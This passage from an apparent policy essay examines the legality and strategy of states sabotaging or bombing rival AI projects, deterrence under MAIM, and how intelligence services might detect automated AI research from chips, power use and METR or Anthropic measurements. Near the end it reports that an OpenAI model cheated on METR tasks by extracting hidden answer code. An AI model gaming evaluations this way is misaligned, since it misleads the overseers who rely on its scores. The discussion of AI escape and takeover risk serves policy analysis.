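The closest precedent is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, which Israel defended as self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for it, though its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only to Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. The resolution also said the attack threatened the whole system of international nuclear inspections, to which Iraq had submitted. The same concern would apply to a future system of AI inspections.

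When Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, the UN Security Council passed no resolution. This silence is weak evidence that the law had changed, although some writers read it that way. Israel did not admit the strike until 2018, so it offered no legal argument for anyone to accept or reject. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and had little desire to attract inspectors. Governments may also stay silent because they are relieved, without believing that another state could lawfully do the same.

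Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, which the United States joined nine days later, prompted a fuller legal debate. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, to remove the threat of an Iranian nuclear weapon. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, concluded from the public facts that Israel's use of force was almost certainly illegal, because nothing showed that Iran was about to attack with a weapon it had not built. Israel's defenders replied that the attack was part of a war already under way, since the two countries had exchanged missiles in 2024.

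That reply is weaker when a state strikes again after a truce, as the United States did in 2026. A ceasefire had ended the fighting of June 2025, and on the stricter view a new round of bombing needs a new or imminent attack to justify it. The United States and China could not use the reply at all to justify strikes on each other, because they have no armed conflict to continue.

### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

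Hendrycks and Khoja write that states could disrupt a rival's project in the name of self-preservation and justify it without difficulty, both diplomatically and at home. They may be right about the politics, but the legal case is much weaker because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a motive of self-preservation does not meet that requirement.

LawAI, a legal research institute, worries that one nuclear power's AGI could disable another's arsenal. That might well be an armed attack, and a state that saw it coming within hours could invoke the *Caroline* test for anticipatory self-defence. Training a model that might one day be able to do this is several steps before such an attack.

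The International Court of Justice addressed a related question in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States for arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had complained of Nicaragua's military build-up, among other things. The judges held that no general rule of international law limits how heavily a state may arm itself, beyond the limits it has accepted. They also reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. American government lawyers have long rejected that threshold, but they still require an actual or imminent use of force. It is therefore difficult to see how amassing chips could be an armed attack when amassing missiles is not.

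The danger of losing control fits self-defence even less well, because if a rival's system escaped and killed people everywhere, including in the country that built it, no government would have ordered an attack. The closest legal plea is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. But the UN's International Law Commission, which set out the plea in 2001, ruled it out for breaches of the most basic norms, including the ban on aggression.

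The one legal opening for such strikes comes from a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. A state could argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence also puts its survival at stake, but the judges were considering which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, so the passage does not create that right. The judges also held that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A government that publicly promises to bomb any data centre running recursive self-improvement may therefore breach the UN Charter by making the promise, even if it does so years before it has any intelligence about a rival project.

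Quieter sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run without breaking anything, may fall short of a use of force, though the victim could still call it a violation of its sovereignty. International law lets a state answer another's breach with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. A company that trains a larger model today does not breach international law. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a member that secretly trained one would be in breach, and the others might lawfully disrupt its work by non-violent means.

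The treaty would give less legal support to bombing. It could not override the UN Charter, and it would not bind countries that never signed, which are the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. The Security Council could authorise a strike by declaring an unlicensed project a threat to the peace. If Washington and Beijing both wanted that, and no other permanent member used its veto, a strike on a third country could be legal. But either of the two could veto a strike on itself. The law therefore allows the most scope for enforcement against weak states, and offers almost no justification for an attack by one AI superpower on the other.

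### The data centre as a target

Even a state with a right to use force may attack only lawful targets. The usual test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has not, although the United States accepts much of it as customary law. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

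Many commercial data centres could meet that test in a war. War on the Rocks describes the Pentagon's dependence on privately owned cloud systems for critical work and the resulting legal ambiguity. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American air force general, argued that data infrastructure will be key to connecting missiles, aircraft, drones and space systems. A data centre that connects these systems for an army is a military objective even if a retailer owns it and most of its customers are civilians.

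Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say that the United States also attacked data centres, and one site hit early in the fighting handled banking transactions that reportedly paid Iran's Revolutionary Guards. States have long disagreed about whether paying soldiers contributes to military action. The American government counts objects that sustain a war effort, while most other states want a closer link to the fighting. These attacks happened during a war, and the fact that belligerents carried them out does not establish that they were lawful.

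A preventive strike on a training site is harder to defend because the model inside may have no military user yet. The word "purpose" in the test covers intended future use, but the attacker needs evidence of that intention. The possibility that a capable model could later design weapons is not enough, since it would apply to almost any large computer. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. That harm includes harm to engineers at the site and, if the site also serves hospitals or banks, probably some of the consequences of those services failing.

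### What an honest mistake changes

Suppose the first government bombs the suspicious data centre, then learns that the cautious agency was right and the company was training an ordinary commercial model. The government's leaders had sincerely believed, on credible evidence, that they were stopping recursive self-improvement.

Sincere belief in the intelligence would matter most to the people who carried out the attack. The law of war judges a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact can clear a defendant if it removes the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A pilot who bombed what everyone took for a military site might have committed no crime.

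The state is less well protected. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf during the 1980s. The United States had claimed self-defence after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another, an American warship. Other mines moored nearby carried Iranian serial numbers. The court found this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the plea failed because a state claiming self-defence must prove the attack on it. The court also treated the necessity of using force as an objective matter, with no margin for the attacker's own judgement. Some lawyers would still excuse a reasonable mistake about an imminent attack, and the question is not settled. But a court that did not accept matching serial numbers as proof would be unlikely to accept an electricity bill and an ambiguous phone call as grounds for striking a suspected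 AI project.

In the invented case, the argument may not apply at all, because a mistake can help an attacker only if the facts, as the attacker believed them to be, would have justified the attack. The leaders believed that a rival was automating its AI research. Even if they had been right, there would have been no armed attack to defend against, so they could not rely on their mistake. The bombed country would clearly have suffered an armed attack, and would have its own right of self-defence under Article 51.

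## The case against threats, and for restraint and resilience

A state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project may not deter the rival. The rival may not know what would trigger an attack, may doubt that it would come, or may expect to lose as much by giving in as by carrying on. Critics began raising these objections within weeks after MAIM appeared in March 2025, but they disagree about what to do. Mazarr and some of his RAND colleagues would drop the threat against AI projects, while David Abecassis of MIRI would keep it and tie it to something easier to observe.

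### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, tested MAIM against general deterrence theory in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay in which he spoke for himself and not for the institute. For a threat to deter, he argues, seven things must be true:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
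3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits at all.

His example is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. Nobody can invade the island without starting an attack, an invasion fleet is hard to hide, and both governments know what an invasion is, so a full-scale assault meets the first three conditions. Slower pressure meets them less well. Strategists call this salami slicing, or taking so little at a time that no single step seems worth a war.

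MAIM's main red line, the intelligence recursion, is vulnerable to salami slicing, because a developer that automates slightly more of its research each month never takes a step that plainly justifies an attack. Abecassis also thinks a recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could carry out a recursion, would also cover ordinary commercial development, because a model that is very good at programming is probably good at AI research too. In the invented case, the company might then be in breach by training a commercial model, which would make both agencies right.

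Monitoring is even harder, because developers themselves cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities, such as how good it will be at finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it work on its own. Even a foreign spy who stole a developer's internal forecasts could not rely on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. The only alternative he finds is to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. He calls this blackmail, knows of no precedent for it, and warns that a state would have to examine any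 transparency it won this way very carefully.

The problem may be less circular than he suggests. A rival might accept inspections because it fears that a badly informed enemy will attack on suspicion alone. But then the threat works only because a mistaken attack is a real possibility.

The third condition, a clearly stated line, is the easiest to repair, since governments could refine the wording in talks.

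On the fourth condition, Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, since developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version. He also cites two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects, but they continued. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the designers and players assume about sabotage.

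A state's willingness to sabotage a rival's AI project is doubtful because the rival could hit back. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that this threat can deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to show that a vague red line can work. If those warnings work, they should also discourage China from crippling an American data centre. The escalation ladder reduces the doubt about willingness somewhat, by letting a state show its resolve in small steps.

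The sixth condition conflicts with MAIM's own premise. If superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, and losing the race would mean subjugation, a state would have good reason to risk a delay of some months for a chance to win. To deter it, rivals would probably have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then lose much of the appeal of deterrence by denial, which strategists usually consider less likely to escalate. This problem depends on the fourth condition, however. If sabotage could reliably stop a project for good, the state would have no chance of winning to justify the risk.

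The last condition may favour MAIM. Cautious leaders might refuse to spend a fortune on a project that saboteurs will probably ruin, even if the odds slightly favour trying. But fear of losing can make leaders gamble, and where private companies do the research, a government can join the race by leaving them alone. Abecassis thinks the deep uncertainty about AI could make governments careful or lead them to assume the worst.

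### What a rival gains by stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already put the problem of the sixth condition more simply in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that halting brings "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), because the state loses its programme either way.

A threat of sabotage can deter a state only if being sabotaged would leave it worse off than halting. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing the project is worth 100 to the state, halting is worth 0, and saboteurs have a 90% chance of stopping the project. If losing the project to sabotage is also worth 0, carrying on is worth 10 on average, so the state should continue. The same is true for any chance of sabotage short of certainty. If being sabotaged is instead worth −20, carrying on is worth 10 − 18, or −8, on average,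 so halting is better.

A state could well lose more from an attack than from halting its project. If it has not yet built its data centres, halting saves it that money, so the objection is weakest against a planned project and grows stronger as the project nears completion. The loss from halting also depends on what the state must give up. If its rivals object only to an intelligence recursion, it can forgo that and keep its commercial models, whereas it could lose both in an attack on its data centres. But if Abecassis is right that any workable line must cover ordinary development, halting would again mean a large loss.

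The RAND commentary also warned that a threatened state might hurry to build superintelligence. Mazarr returns to the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, pointing out that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Each side would therefore want to get there quickly and would watch the other's progress obsessively. Mazarr and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

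Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. Their reply depends on whether the rival is seeking that dominance, which the two agencies in the invented case dispute.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

Wildeford and Delaney question whether one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Between 2022 and 2025 AI improved quickly but without a sudden leap, and China stayed about six months behind. Most estimates from late 2026 are similar. Wildeford and Delaney also think China could very likely steal the weights of an American model, given the security of the time. A country behind in AI could still protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

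Hendrycks replied in the comments below their essay that a recursion could turn a small gap in time into a large gap in capability. He also suggested that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. His point about time is a good one, since steady progress under human researchers is weak evidence about progress without them. But he also accepts that states have less reason to attack if they are confident the gap will stay small. The case for sabotage then depends mostly on the recursion, which is the hardest thing to observe.

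Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would act in time. Leaders see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, they would have to see a large training run as close to an act of war, and be confident enough in that judgement to risk a real war over it. One side might also mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, if states fear superintelligence as much as MAIM requires, nobody had yet seen them go beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects. He left the question for others to study. Leaders may not have been afraid yet, or some sabotage may have gone unnoticed.

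Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find four of them missing from MAIM: a clear red line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain. The ability to retaliate might not survive a first attack, retaliation might not succeed, and people could lose control of AI in a way they could not lose control of a warhead. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. This answers some of these concerns, but any threat needs some shared understanding of what would trigger it.

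Delaney later quantified his doubts in his paper for IAPS. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. They are one researcher's judgements, but they also imply a roughly 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which he does not dwell on. That need not mean war, since American developers might just move to better-protected sites, but it is a large risk to accept for a one-in-four chance of success.

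### Mazarr's alternative

Not all the critics want restraint. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens them, and makes their progress difficult to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and note that it could still allow a decisive American victory. The concealment could backfire, because a rival that attacks anyway would have worse information.

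Mazarr wants a calmer standoff he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would write the promise into its official doctrine. The two governments would also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate anyone. Washington could start by using its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends.

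Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, so he also wants much better intelligence on foreign AI, which he thinks will come to matter more than reports on foreign armies, and enough investment at home that the United States never falls decisively behind. Most of all, he wants resilience. The AI industry would disperse, conceal and defend its sites, and keep spare capacity. The rest of the country would strengthen cybersecurity, protect power and water systems, and practice running essential services when some equipment has failed.

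Mazarr's plan still includes a threat, because he wants any attacker to expect retaliation. He argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side knowing it could not strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Retaliation also has a clearer trigger than a preventive strike, since a government knows when missiles have hit its data centre. But it may not know when a saboteur has quietly spoiled a training run, so Mazarr's threat protects less well against covert attacks.

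He also recommends hiding parts of the American AI system while learning as much as possible about the Chinese one. These measures would conflict if both governments adopted them, since each would be hiding parts of its system that the other was trying harder to observe. A government could instead protect its projects mainly through dispersal and spare capacity, which do not depend on secrecy, and leave the projects' purpose open to inspection.

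### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy, AGI Rideout, without predicting how AI will develop. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, instead of launching missiles on the first warning. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand attacks and other disruptions, and develop ways to counter military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce at short notice. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than win the race or slow it down.

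Resilience gives a state less reason to act on doubtful intelligence. If the government in the invented case believed that it could cope with a rival's success, at least for a while, it could wait for better evidence. A missed detection would do less harm, so the government could accept more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its rival would also have less to gain by attacking first.

Such resilience would be expensive. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates the American shortfall at $500 billion or more in additional computing capacity by 2030, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. Demand for AI computing also exceeds supply, so companies would be tempted to use any spare chips, which might then be unavailable in an emergency.

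China might also see half a trillion dollars' worth of extra computing power as preparation for a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja regard hardening as a bad sign when a state also refuses to talk. Delaney's IAPS paper lists hardened data centres among the policies for people who would rather see the United States race than submit to MAIM. The same construction could serve a cautious government or an ambitious one, and a rival would need inspections or some other assurance to tell which it was facing.

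### A red line around chips

Abecassis would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier. He suggests drawing the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States would then try to prevent advanced AI development altogether, instead of policing its last and most dangerous stage.

This does better on his first three conditions because governments would only have to count chips, not work out what they were for, as with Yudkowsky's ban on large clusters. A state would also have more time to respond to a breach. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines once inspections have made them practical, and they expect threats over a recursion to lead to those inspections. Abecassis instead wants to begin with a line that states can already see.

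It does worse on the sixth condition. A country that gives up large data centres also gives up much of the commercial and scientific value of AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. This strengthens the objection from Rehman and colleagues, because the country would lose even more by halting. The United States and China have also already built what the line would forbid. A threat would have to make them stop expanding or dismantle what they have, and strategists generally consider it harder to make a state undo something than to dissuade it from starting. This may be why Abecassis also wants researchers to study inducements, such as a promised share in the benefits of AI.

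Falling costs would also weaken the line over time. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models efforts to keep dangerous AI away from untrustworthy actors. In the model, more actors want a capability as it gets cheaper, and export controls and rules on renting computing power delay them only for a limited period. A superpower is a different kind of opponent, but falling costs would help it too.

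### If a rival does pull decisively ahead

Restraint and resilience look least adequate if a rival leaps ahead. Its AI systems might break through every defence, its weapons might develop faster than anyone could counter them, and its earlier promises might no longer bind it. On the last problem, Delaney's paper for IAPS argues that little the United States says before gaining a decisive advantage would constrain it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work. He suggests that it could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block the creation of any successor without the same rule. But he expects Washington to be reluctant to constrain itself that much, and China would still need some way to check that the AI had been given the rule.

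Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. This is a strong objection to a halt, but Mazarr does not propose one and mainly asks each side to promise not to attack the other's AI projects. An air strike would visibly break that promise, and the victim could retaliate. The promise not to use AI to subjugate others is much harder to enforce, and it is the one that would matter most after a decisive breakthrough.

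Mazarr mainly answers that such a breakthrough is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and to be far stronger in some fields than others. In biology and military strategy, for example, so many causes interact that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate results. New weapons would still have to be tested and manufactured. He adds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that crossing a single profound threshold could change everything. In that case he would rely on the investment and resilience already in place to absorb the shock.

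His point about manufacturing is persuasive, because even a brilliant design takes time to build. His confidence that AI itself will improve gradually is harder to justify, because of Hendrycks's point about recursion. Frelinger and Mueller avoid relying on a forecast by preparing for any course AI might take, but nobody knows whether their countermeasures could keep up with weapons designed by a superintelligence. Another RAND paper argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were somewhat more resilient. That finding applies to "plausible intermediate scenarios", which are milder than the one its critics fear.

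Nuclear weapons may provide a better answer. Delaney notes in the IAPS paper that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable its whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready for use. A rival with superintelligence might therefore still risk losing cities if it attacked. If he is right, protecting missiles and their command systems would do more to reassure a frightened government than protecting data centres.

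In the invented case, a government that followed Mazarr's advice would leave the suspicious data centre alone. It would assign more analysts to it, raise it in talks with the rival, and speed up its own research and defences. If the cautious agency was right, the government would have spent some money and avoided bombing a software company. If the other agency was right, the government's safety would depend on whether its own AI and nuclear forces could hold off whatever the rival had built.

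## Whether a state can tell how far a rival AI project has got

Advocates of sabotage most often draw the red line at an intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes in his essay for MIRI, Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. To report that a rival had crossed this line, a foreign intelligence service would have to show that the systems were working on their own successors rather than on products for customers, and that people no longer chose the problems or judged the results. Sending the researchers home for a month could show whether the work carried on without them, but no outsider can run that test.

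A government planning to attack would also need to know which site housed the work, whether copies were running elsewhere, how fast the models were improving, and how long it could safely wait. It could justify a protest or closer surveillance with much less information.

### Buildings, chips and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they give off a great deal of heat. Analysts with satellite images can follow the construction, count cooling units and substations, and estimate how much electricity a site could use. From that they can estimate very roughly how many chips it holds.

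Outside observers cannot see what the chips are doing. Recursive self-improvement would consist mostly of running many copies of a model and training experimental ones, which ordinary developers do every day. The pattern of power use might offer a hint, since customer demand tends to follow working hours, while AI systems doing research would have no reason to stop at night. But a steady load could also come from customers in other time zones or from one long training run. In the invented case, the unexplained electricity is good evidence that somebody understated the site's business, but it does little to show that anything more is going on.

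Chip purchases are similarly ambiguous. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American officials discovering that China is stockpiling high-end chips. They conclude that China is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans, but the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. Purchases can also make a project look smaller than it is, because a company can rent computing power abroad.

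### Staff, intercepts and published models

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed correctly that the Americans were working on a bomb. His reasoning worked because physicists normally published such research. AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret, so a dozen researchers who stop publishing may only have joined one of these companies. A hiring freeze is also ambiguous, because the laboratory may have automated its research or run short of money.

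Intercepted communications are more promising because they could reveal who is making the decisions. But they record what the staff believe, and the staff may misjudge their own project. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. A foreign analyst who overheard an employee sincerely report a 12-fold gain, and took it as the speed-up of the whole project, would overestimate that speed-up about sixfold.

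Some intercepted messages may also be deliberately false. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false evidence that it is further behind than it is. A rival intelligence service that knows this will discount reassuring messages, which makes it hard for an innocent company to clear itself.

Published models are the easiest evidence to check because anyone can test them. They show the capabilities a developer had some months earlier and was willing to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. It calls increasingly automated AI research a possible source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that was.

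Anthropic's record shows how much an outsider can miss by looking only at released models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. The AI blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A foreign intelligence service that judged Anthropic by its releases could therefore have reasonably but wrongly reported no lasting acceleration.

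### Arnold's objection and the defenders' answer

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres, which a state can observe. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. Such an advance may amount to a few lines of code, which a satellite cannot photograph. It also makes the physical evidence harder to interpret, because a site that was too small for a dangerous project last year may be large enough this year with the same chips.

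Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less on it than American developers spent on their frontier models. He quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Their surprise suggested that American intelligence agencies had not looked far enough into DeepSeek's work to give a warning.

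This supports Arnold less than it first seems to. DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report in December 2024 on the model from which it built R1, including an estimate of the training cost. Anyone who read it could have learned much of what later surprised Washington, and a more attentive agency might have given a warning. But DeepSeek wanted people to know about its work. A project that expected sabotage would publish nothing, so the same advance in method would be invisible.

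Arnold also worries about how many places an intelligence service would have to watch. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models in 2025, some spread over several sites. He thinks China probably has the easier task, partly because an open society is easier to spy on. Leading Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though many release open models that foreigners can study. Better spying might not reassure either side, because a spy well enough placed to judge a rival's progress could also steal its methods, and the rival could easily take monitoring for an attempt to overtake it.

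Hendrycks answers, in the post that Abecassis quotes, that a recursion would probably "take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". A large recursion might well leave traces that a small one would not. Thousands of artificial researchers and their experiments need many chips, and a company that diverted those chips from its customers might have to ration its service, postpone products and give up revenue. Several such signs over several months would be much stronger evidence than one satellite image.

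However, a long recursion helps the watchers only if they notice when it begins. If a developer automates its research gradually, they may be unable to tell whether the recursion is in its first month or its tenth, and so cannot tell their government how long it may wait for better evidence. A slow recursion leaves plenty of time to check but is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, and a fast one, though conspicuous, leaves little time. Arnold fears that a government that believes a breakthrough is close will consider waiting more dangerous than attacking, because it would expect to recover more easily from a war than from permanent domination.

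### What developers know about themselves

A source inside an AI developer could tell foreign analysts how automated its research is only if the developer itself knows. In 2026 several companies and evaluators tried to measure this automation. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that most of the existing data came from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and that these might not reflect how far companies had automated their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

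In September Anthropic published some of that evidence, an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research institute Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

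By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements across companies, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

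The index measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Anthropic's own estimates of that pace varied with the month and the reader. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated the figure as 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. A state that stole the private report would therefore have had a less definite answer than the one Anthropic gave the public.

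The September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. In November, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI. An outside intelligence service that tracked only the growth of Anthropic's computing power would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the pace had changed.

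METR had access that no foreign intelligence service could count on, including interviews with staff and scores for unreleased models. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

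METR and Anthropic do not fully agree about Anthropic's early warning threshold either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a developer and its invited reviewers can differ over a threshold the developer wrote, two hostile governments are unlikely to do better with one that neither has defined precisely.

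### Instruments that stopped working

It is hard to tell how far a rival project has got partly because the usual measurements have become unreliable as models have improved. The most rigorous way to measure how much AI helps developers is a controlled trial that randomly assigns the tasks on which each developer may use it. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the raw results probably understated the gain. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

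Surveys can also be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that risks from automated research were low, and found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence either way, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The argument also did not account for the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. A red line at full automation would miss such a speed-up too.

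METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The next trouble came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI that METR (2026) tested in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tried in the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

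| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared privately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise judged that the model fell short even of the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is below its "Critical" one. Both judgements may well be right. But a foreign service would have to assess the model without the private scores, and it would have little reason to trust OpenAI's word.

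Combining many tests helps somewhat. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, but it could not settle on a precise growth rate because several curves fitted the data well. An analyst could use this to tell a minister that progress has sped up, but not when a rival will reach a given level of capability.

### The same figures read as a breach and as no breach

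Suppose that in late November 2026 the Chinese government asks two of its analysts whether Anthropic has begun an intelligence recursion. Both are good at their jobs and have all the figures above.

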